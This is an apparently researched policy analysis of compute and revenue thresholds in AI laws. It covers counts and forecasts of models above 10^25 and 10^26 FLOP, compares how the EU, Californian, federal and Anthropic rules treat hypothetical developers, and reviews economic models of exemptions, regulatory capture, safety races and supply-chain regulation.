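| Hazard | How well training compute tracks it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks on well-secured networks | Probably fairly well, for a limited time | The newest frontier models succeed where a recent predecessor failed; open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months |
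| Turning known flaws into serious exploits | Probably fairly well | The most cyber-capable models gain full control in 20 of 41 tasks; Kimi K3 in none |
| Finding software flaws | Weakly | Models with 3.6 billion active parameters detect a flaw used to showcase Mythos, but raise many false alarms |
| Large numbers of attacks on old weaknesses | Poorly | Attackers use cheap open models and need no new abilities |
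| Helping novices with dangerous biology | Unknown | Trials have not compared large and small models |
| Specialised biological design | Poorly between kinds of model; better within one family | Tools of concern use little compute; scale adds far more viral skill when the data include viruses |
| Fraud and manipulation | Weakly | Training for persuasion and better instructions appear to matter more than size |
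| Sexual deepfakes | Hardly at all | Image models far below every threshold are sufficient |

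## Counts of the models and companies that each threshold covers

There is no complete public count of the models above either the EU or the American compute threshold. More than 50 models have probably passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while fewer have passed the American threshold of 10^26 than forecasters expected in 2025. The American laws then apply financial tests to decide which developers carry the heaviest duties. These tests can exempt a developer above the compute threshold, but they cannot extend the duties to a developer whose hazardous model falls below it.

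### Models above the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, from twelve developers, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached that threshold. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's count is at least 33.

To find the 33 models, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough chips to train a model above the threshold, then searched leaderboards for other models that scored as well as those known to be above it. Only nine of the 33 have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates. For many of the others, it inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. For instance, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below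 the EU threshold.

Errors of that size matter because many models are close to the threshold. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. One of them is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI counted the model because it outperformed an earlier model that used 10^25.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it goes as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, which came out after the list ends, is also above 10^26, while GPT-5 is too close to the threshold to classify.

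### Two forecasts from one database

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how each year's new models would be spread across levels of training compute, then counted those above each threshold. For the end of 2026, their central forecasts were 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (range 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 FLOP (range 12 to 38). By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP.

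A threshold can also move with the largest training run to date, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. One forecast is that this would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth. Under a fixed threshold, the number of new models covered rises each year.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) set out a more detailed method. It starts with the largest run of each year:

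largest run = spending on chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

In the central scenario, spending grows about 3-fold a year, computing speed per dollar 1.3-fold and the length of the training run 1.13-fold. Training compute therefore grows about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold that Epoch AI had observed. The method assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. It also assumes that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%. For each year, it draws that number of models from the distribution and counts how many exceed the threshold.

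Epoch AI's main projection gave about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The count accelerates because 10^26 FLOP changes from an exceptional amount of compute to an ordinary one. Epoch AI's low scenario gave 10 models for 2027 and 61 for 2030, and its high scenario gave 80 and 528.

The two studies that forecast 24 and 30 models for about the same date both extrapolated from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so the similarity of their forecasts doesn't independently confirm either one.

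Epoch AI counted only models that involved a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and its offshoot R1 count as one. The forecast also leaves out unannounced models and many small models that are not notable. These omissions make little difference near the frontier but a large difference at lower thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and considered only 156 of them notable.

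### The forecasts against 2026

The forecast for the EU threshold is probably on track. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came out over about 27 months, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Even if the pace stayed the same, another 22 would come out by the end of 2026, bringing the total to 55, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

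The central forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold look too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported that some took considerably less, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include post-training.

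Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above 10^26, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If the new guess is right, Nesov's earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series was at least three times too high. Epoch AI's estimate for the original Opus 4 now looks doubtful as well.

Anthropic is only one developer, and it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But the largest known training run has also grown more slowly than the forecasts assumed. If it had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. In September 2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, which used about a quarter of that compute.

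Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains the slowdown partly by a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have occupied half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Reasoning training offered comparable gains with much less compute. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

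Epoch AI's low scenario for the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP assumed that investment would level off, but Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The number of models could still end up near the low scenario despite this spending, because developers can spend heavily on experiments and on running their models without making any single training run very large.

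The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. That list may eventually replace some of this guesswork with official figures. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) already provides a rough unofficial count of the models subject to the EU's lighter duties, which start at around 10^23 FLOP. It found 39 of the training-data summaries that developers must publish and concluded that about 20 more were missing. This implies about 60 models, excluding older ones whose developers have until 2027 to comply.

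### What the money tests measure

California's $500 million revenue test mainly measures ability to pay. According to the text on the California Department of Technology's website, it counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, whatever they sell. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model could therefore pass the test on grocery sales. A laboratory whose revenue for the year first passed $500 million in March would not become a "large frontier developer" until the following January.

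Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a narrower test, which would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. AI revenue is a rough measure of how widely people use a developer's models. It works poorly for open-weight models, since a developer can give one to millions of people and earn almost nothing.

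Of these measures, research spending probably tracks hazard most closely, because it pays for the data, experiments and post-training that can make a model more capable without a larger final training run. But it still measures effort, and a developer can spend $1 billion on a mediocre model. The total also depends on accounting choices, such as how a company divides the cost of its chips between research and serving customers.

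New York's original $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by its price. It therefore gave almost no information about hazard beyond what the amount of compute gives. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. As prices fell, the threshold would have exempted larger and larger models without any vote by the legislature. It would also have favoured developers that could get chips cheaply.

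The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into three tiers by compute, revenue and spending, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The lowest tier depends on compute alone and carries only basic reporting duties. A "large" developer must also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It would have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. For a "very large" developer, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. It would have to hire a licensed outside organisation, with access to unredacted records, to assess its safety measures continuously.

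These amounts are totals over 36 months and include affiliates, so they are easier to reach than they look. The "large" tier's $1 billion averages about $333 million a year. At its latest rate, Anthropic spends $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in little more than three months, although not all of that would count as development. Its compute bill for 2023 would have been less than half of the $1 billion.

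The bill would let officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Officials could therefore adjust for growing training budgets, but Congress would have to change the law before they could adjust for efficiency gains. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria every year. It also says that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense.

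### The EU's further criteria

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the estimated training cost, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the numbers of business users and end users.

Parameter count and data size add little information beyond compute, though they could help when a developer won't disclose a model's compute. The total parameter count can also mislead for mixture-of-experts models.

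The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Reaching that number gives the Commission a reason to designate even a small model as a systemic risk if many companies depend on it, but designation is not automatic. Reach matters more for faults in a popular model, which can affect thousands of companies at once, than for biological attacks, which might need only one user. The Commission's research arm has commissioned expert studies on how to apply such criteria, including one on reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

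### Five developers under four rules

The hypothetical developers below show how the rules differ. All of them make general-purpose models and offer them in Europe and the United States.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Profitable firm that distils small models | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 billion, all from AI | $400 million |
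| Chinese open-weight laboratory | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $200 million, all from AI | $700 million |
| Large company new to AI | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 billion, including $50 million from AI | $300 million |
| Academic group | 10^24 FLOP | None | $5 million |

The next table applies the rules, assuming that each developer keeps up these amounts for three years and that the Commission designates none of the smaller models.

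| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory | Covered | Basic duties only | Lowest tier | Covered, through spending |
| Distilling firm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese laboratory | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company new to AI | Covered | All duties | Lowest tier | Not covered |
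| Academic group | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The well-funded laboratory has the largest training run and research budget of the five, so it may be the most dangerous. But because it sells almost nothing, California would not require it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require one either, even after the laboratory had spent $6 billion over three years, because its revenue over those years would be only $30 million.

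A company new to AI that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would face California's heaviest duties if its other businesses bring in $50 billion. Those duties could easily be unnecessary, because developers differ so much in efficiency that an inexperienced one might use that much compute and still produce a mediocre model. The EU would at least let the company argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The FRONTIER Act would leave the company in the lowest tier if its three-year spending were $900 million.

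The EU covers the Chinese laboratory because the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The American laws don't cover it only because its compute is too low. If its largest run increased to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, California would impose only the basic duties, but the FRONTIER Act would treat the laboratory, with its $600 million in revenue and $2.1 billion in spending over three years, as a large developer.

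Open-weight models from such laboratories can be hazardous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test by Epoch AI, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users.

Leaving out the academic group is usually sensible, but not if it has trained a specialised biological model like Evo 2, which none of the four rules would cover.

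Much of the difference between the American rules and Anthropic's proposal comes down to how they join their conditions:

SB 53, heavier duties: compute AND revenue

FRONTIER Act, large developers: compute AND revenue AND spending

Anthropic's framework: compute AND (AI revenue OR spending)

A rule covers fewer developers when it requires them to meet all of its thresholds rather than any one. If the FRONTIER Act required developers to meet either the revenue or the spending threshold instead of both, the well-funded laboratory and the company new to AI would move up to the "large" tier. If Anthropic's framework required both, it would no longer cover the well-funded laboratory, leaving none of the five developers covered.

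None of these changes would cover the distilling firm, because every rule also requires a large training run. Anthropic's framework would cover it if compute were one of several alternative criteria, since the firm earns $2 billion a year from AI. But the same change would also cover a company that earned $600 million from transcription software and had never trained a dangerous model. New York's original clause on distilled models was more precise because it depended on how a developer had made its model, although the $100 million cost floor might still have exempted the firm.

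## Economic models of thresholds, competition and safety spending

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, and it also changes how developers behave. Economists have studied such cutoffs for decades, and their models give some idea of who gains from a cutoff and when it makes firms spend less on safety. Most of the models predate the AI laws, and some rest on assumptions that fit AI badly.

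### Fixed costs and the notch

Part of the cost of obeying a rule stays the same however large the firm is. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), a legal scholar's analysis of small-business exemptions, writes the cost per unit of size as:

average cost = fixed cost ÷ size + variable cost ÷ size

The first term shrinks as the firm grows. Suppose, for illustration, that safety tests, reports and audits cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm earning $100 million, 2% at $500 million and 0.2% at $5 billion. If the smallest firm normally keeps 15% of its revenue as profit, it loses two-thirds of that profit, while the effect on the largest firm is small.

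Exempting small firms removes this burden but creates a notch, a sudden jump in cost at the threshold. If a developer expects to gain $8 million by training slightly past the threshold but would then owe $10 million in compliance costs, it will stop just short.

The number of developers in that position depends on how much they lose by cutting back. Suppose a developer's income from a model rises with the logarithm of its training compute, as capability roughly does, and that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated. If the developer's ideal run is x times the threshold of 10^26, then cutting it to the threshold costs:

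loss = $70 million × x × (ln x − 1 + 1/x)

The loss is about $8 million for an ideal run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and reaches $10 million at about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Every developer whose ideal run lies between 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore train just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

Reducing the cost of compliance helps less than one might expect. If compliance cost $1 million instead of $10 million, developers with ideal runs of up to about 1.17 × 10^26 would still cut back to stay under the threshold, because a run slightly smaller than the ideal is worth almost as much. But a developer that expects a larger run to put it ahead of its rivals may value the extra compute far more than this formula assumes, and would then go ahead with the larger run.

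### Less hazard, or the same hazard by other means

Cutting a training run from 1.5 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP would lower a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 1.6 points, based on the slope from the Llama models. That equals about six weeks of progress at the pace since late 2024. A developer that accepts this loss has a slightly less capable and probably slightly less hazardous model, but it also avoids the safety duties.

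The developer may not have to accept the loss. In the example, reaching the higher capability by ordinary training costs $35 million in extra compute plus $10 million in compliance. If the developer can reach it for $40 million by distillation or other methods that the threshold does not count, it will use them. The hazard is then the same, but the developer has spent $5 million more than the compute would have cost it without the law, and it reports nothing to the regulator. Even without the law, the developer would have preferred methods that cost less than $35 million.

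Some methods are much cheaper than that. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, which would be under $700,000 for a run at the threshold. California counts fine-tuning compute toward its threshold, but a developer can easily keep pre-training far enough below the threshold to fit the extra 1%.

Louis Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) models the general problem of firms that shrink to escape a rule. In the model, when a firm cuts its output to become exempt, each product does more harm because the firm no longer takes the required precautions. Suppose a regulated firm makes 150 products that do 1 unit of harm each, and would make 100 if exempt. Total harm falls if each exempt product does less than 1.5 units of harm. If each does 2, total harm rises from 150 to 200.

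Kaplow concludes that firms' incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. A rule can benefit society even if it doesn't make production safer, because its cost discourages a harmful activity. These results depend on the government measuring the quantity that causes the harm. Training compute is not that quantity, so a developer can reduce it without reducing the hazard.

Comparing models just below a compute threshold with those just above it would provide evidence of which outcome is more common. If the models below were clearly weaker, the threshold would be restraining capability. Equal capability would suggest that developers were avoiding the threshold, particularly if many models were clustered below it, as firms have clustered below size limits in labour and securities law.

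### Who gains from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Established firms would rather have the state use its power to keep out competitors than give them subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

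Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

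People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese's chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large established companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators.

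The American AI laws don't fit the simple version of capture well, because they place heavier duties on the largest developers and exempt small ones. One explanation, from Stigler's article, is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation tends to treat them generously. For example, under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

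A large developer's support for regulation does not show whether it wants to reduce hazard or hinder competitors. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover Anthropic itself, which looks unselfish, but it would also cover a heavily funded newcomer with little revenue, which could be both dangerous and a serious competitor. Lobbying by established developers for duties that hurt newcomers without reducing hazard would be better evidence of regulatory capture. If they consistently sought exemptions for their closest challengers, that would be evidence against capture.

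Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm would gain from a rule that also raises its own costs. They consider a dominant firm that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. When the rivals' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. In slightly rearranged form, the price rises by:

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × R))

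Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. D measures how sharply customers cut purchases when the price rises, S measures how sharply rivals expand output, and R is the rivals' market share. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

If D is 1, S is 2 and rivals hold 40% of the market, the price rises by 44 cents for every dollar added to the rivals' marginal cost. The dominant firm profits from any rule that adds less than 44 cents to its own average cost for each of those dollars. If customers can easily switch to something else, so that D is 5, the price rises by only 14 cents. Free open-weight models from developers the law doesn't cover could limit the price rise in AI in this way.

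Salop and Scheffman considered raising rivals' costs a more credible tactic than selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, because the dominant firm doesn't have to sacrifice profits first. For instance, a mandatory product standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

A fixed compliance cost, however, does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps the dominant firm only if it makes rivals leave or deters newcomers from entering. An exemption for small firms removes this effect for those below the threshold. The firms most at risk are those just above it, which pay the full cost out of modest revenue. If prices and the largest firms' market shares stayed the same after a law took effect, there would be little evidence of the effect the theory describes.

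*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes a way to influence regulation without lobbying for a rule. In the paper's setup, two players choose which AI models to use in a market whose rules a regulator selects. Sometimes the release of one more model makes the regulator switch to rules that help one player and hurt the other, even though neither player ends up using the new model. The paper calls this a "Poisoned Apple". Its simulations cover all 8,178 selections of at least two models from a set of 13, for each type of game and regulatory goal.

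This tactic works only if the regulator adjusts the rules whenever the available technology changes, so it does not work against a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It could work against a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, because a developer could train one enormous model, never sell it widely, and so raise the threshold above the compute used for its other models.

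### Exempting small firms

Exempting small firms from a rule is efficient if complying would cost them more than the harm it would prevent. Bradford's model supports exemptions because it combines fixed compliance costs with benefits that grow in proportion to the firm's size. Suppose the rule in the earlier example, which costs each firm $10 million, prevents harm worth 3% of a firm's revenue. It would prevent $3 million of harm at a firm with $100 million in revenue and $15 million at one with $500 million, so its benefits would exceed its cost only above about $333 million in revenue. Bradford finds the case for exemptions more ambiguous after accounting for the cost of administering them and the combined effect of many rules.

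Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, reached a related result for rules that are lighter for small firms. In their model, regulators tax harmful output, and collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the agency. If compliance gets relatively cheaper as firms grow, lighter treatment for small firms can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. Kaplow points out that Brock and Evans assume the government can see how productive each firm is. A regulator that sees only size can't tell a naturally small firm from one that has shrunk to avoid the rule.

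Kaplow also shows that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption. A firm that is undecided between staying regulated and shrinking to qualify for the exemption would save on compliance by shrinking but lose an equal amount of profit, so raising the exemption slightly brings it no net gain. Lawmakers should instead consider how that firm's shrinking changes the harm, and how much more would be produced by firms that the old threshold was holding back.

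The assumption that harm grows with the size of the firm is especially doubtful for AI. A laboratory with $10 million in revenue could release a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe. If a rule costs any frontier developer $10 million and prevents $20 million in expected harm, it is worthwhile whether the developer earns $100 million or $5 billion. Exempting the smaller developer would be right only if its models were less hazardous, or if the cost would force it to close and the public would lose more from the closure than it gained in safety.

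Small firms can also have weaker reasons to be careful. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all it can lose. The efficient level of precaution minimises:

cost of precaution + probability of accident × harm

A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm puts its assets in place of the harm, so it spends too little.

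A $2 million precaution that cut the yearly probability of a $1 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. If the law made firms pay for all the harm they caused, a firm with $1 billion or more in assets would buy it. A firm with $50 million would not, because it could lose no more than that and would save only $250,000 in expected liability. A firm would need at least $400 million in assets for the precaution to save it as much as it cost.

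Shavell finds that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take proper care. A firm that buys the precaution avoids liability entirely, rather than just reducing its chance of being liable. In the example, the assets a firm needs for the precaution to be worth buying fall from $400 million to $200 million.

Insurance is an incomplete remedy. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it has little reason to buy. Compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and price the policy accordingly. When they can't, an insured firm may take even less care than before. Lawmakers could also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms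 that ought to be allowed to operate. The 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of only about $100,000, which its owner may be able to pay without having millions in reserve.

Direct safety regulation avoids these difficulties if the regulator knows what to require. Kaplow finds it ironic that lawmakers often exempt firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, since economists often cite those same firms to justify safety regulation.

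California's revenue test only partly measures a developer's resources, because a laboratory with few sales may still have billions from investors. Even the largest developers could not pay for the damage from the worst disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, so for these Shavell's argument supports regulating developers of every size. The argument would be weaker if small developers turned out to be as careful as large ones, perhaps because their customers insisted on it or their founders feared the same disasters.

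### Races between developers

A developer might neglect safety because of competition as well as liability. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

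A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. When e is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a greater risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

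s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions if the formula gives a higher number. When e and μ both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five. This raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 80%.

The results also depend on what teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set to 0.5. When μ is higher, differences in capability matter more and a team gains relatively little by cutting safety.

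| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

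Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. This conflicts with competition policy, which normally treats a market with fewer firms as worse. By the same reasoning, an exemption that helps newcomers enter could increase the risk. Disclosure could also increase it if developers could see how close their rivals were, although published safety frameworks need not reveal that.

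The model has no regulator, but adding a simple one shows that a threshold covering only half the field can still make the race safer. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, e and μ equal 1, and the law requires one team to maintain a safety level of 0.8. The exempt team's best choice is then about 0.69, up from 0.5 without the law, because its rival is no longer cutting safety to get ahead. The probability of disaster falls from 50% to about 27%. But the exempt team wins 61% of the time, so the covered team has good reason to complain.

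These conclusions assume a race with one prize, in which developers can move faster by doing less safety work. In cyber security, open-weight models have caught up with the leading closed ones within months, which suggests that being first has so far brought only a temporary advantage. Customers may also prefer safer models, in which case safety work would help developers compete. If developers with a comfortable lead spent no more on safety than those in a close contest, that would be evidence against the economic model.

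Armstrong and colleagues also assume that no outcome is worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops this assumption and asks when self-interest would lead countries to pause work on superintelligence. If its rival is also pausing, the leading country does better to pause when:

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L ÷ (1 − s) − 1

C is the harm from a catastrophe and W is the harm from losing, both measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. L is the leader's chance of losing if both pause, B is the advantage of racing alone, s is the chance that racing ends safely, and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

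Suppose the harm from losing is 1, B is 1, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A leader with a 20% chance of losing should pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 0.26. With a 50% chance of losing, the threshold rises to about 2.2. A secure leader should therefore pause at much lower stakes. This depends on leaders recognising the danger, and the model would fail if secure leaders still chose to race when they thought a catastrophe was likely and very harmful.

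### Rules for one part of the supply chain

Many companies build products on models that someone else trained, so lawmakers must also decide which of the two to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it. The generalist chooses a level of safety, then the specialist can add to it. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Customers value safety, so in the simplest version the product's revenue equals its final level of safety.

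If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation, for a total of 0.50. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its earlier level. The generalist can then contribute no safety, because it knows the specialist must meet the requirement alone. The specialist pays 0.49², or about 0.240, to earn 0.245, and the profit of about 0.005 is still better than giving up the product. The generalist also earns 0.245 but pays nothing, so its profit is higher than before, while safety has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49.

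With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the legal minimum, a fall of up to a quarter. A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share revenue and their costs rise with the square of the safety they add.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product's safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies prefer this outcome, but without a law neither could trust the other to do its part. The specialist, for example, would have saved money by adding less safety than it had promised.

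The American threshold laws avoid this problem because they apply to developers of large general-purpose models. The warning is more relevant to proposals that would regulate only the uses of AI. The central prediction also assumes that a specialist can supply the safety that the generalist left out. A hospital software company can add checks on medical advice, but it can do little about an open-weight model's knowledge of viruses. The prediction would be wrong if generalists kept up their safety spending after a law imposed new duties on their customers.

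### Standards as a source of trust

The result with two regulated companies supports a more favourable view of compliance costs. Shared standards can help firms by letting others trust them. Similarly, Salop and Scheffman allow that a rule that raises costs may also raise demand, in which case customers can be better off even at a higher price.

A newcomer could gain more from meeting an audited standard than an established firm. A bank choosing an AI supplier may know the largest developers by reputation but have no way to judge a small one. If both meet the same standard, the bank has less reason to prefer the familiar name. An established developer that customers already trust might gain nothing. Suppose the newcomer has annual revenue of $100 million and keeps half of any additional revenue after running costs. If meeting the standard costs $10 million, the newcomer needs $20 million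 of new business to cover it.

On this view, an exemption can hurt the firms it is meant to help. It saves them the cost of complying but leaves them without proof that they meet the standard. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by letting exempt developers volunteer for the same audits. Their choices would also test the theory. If the standard creates trust, some small developers should choose to pay for compliance and win more business as a result.

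## Natural experiments on size thresholds in employment, banking and accounting law

Economic models suggest that some firms will shrink to escape a costly rule, but only observation can show how many do. Employment, banking and accounting law have contained size thresholds for decades. The best evidence on their effects comes from natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing puts similar firms under different rules. For example, a French firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, an elected body that represents the staff, while a similar firm with 49 does not have to.

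### What a threshold lets researchers measure

A regression discontinuity study compares firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. If nothing else changes at that size, the rule caused any jump in outcomes such as audit fees. A difference-in-differences study needs a change in the law. Researchers subtract the change among unaffected firms after the reform from the change among affected firms, which removes any trend the two groups share.

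Both methods can give misleading results if firms choose their side of the threshold. If the firms that would find a rule most expensive stay below the threshold, the firms above it are those that can comply more cheaply, and the comparison understates the rule's cost. Bunching studies use this choice as evidence. Researchers estimate from the rest of the size distribution how many firms there would be at each size without the rule, and treat any surplus just below the threshold as avoidance. But this reveals little about firms far from the threshold, such as a bank with $2 trillion in assets, which will not shrink to $10 billion whatever the rules cost it.

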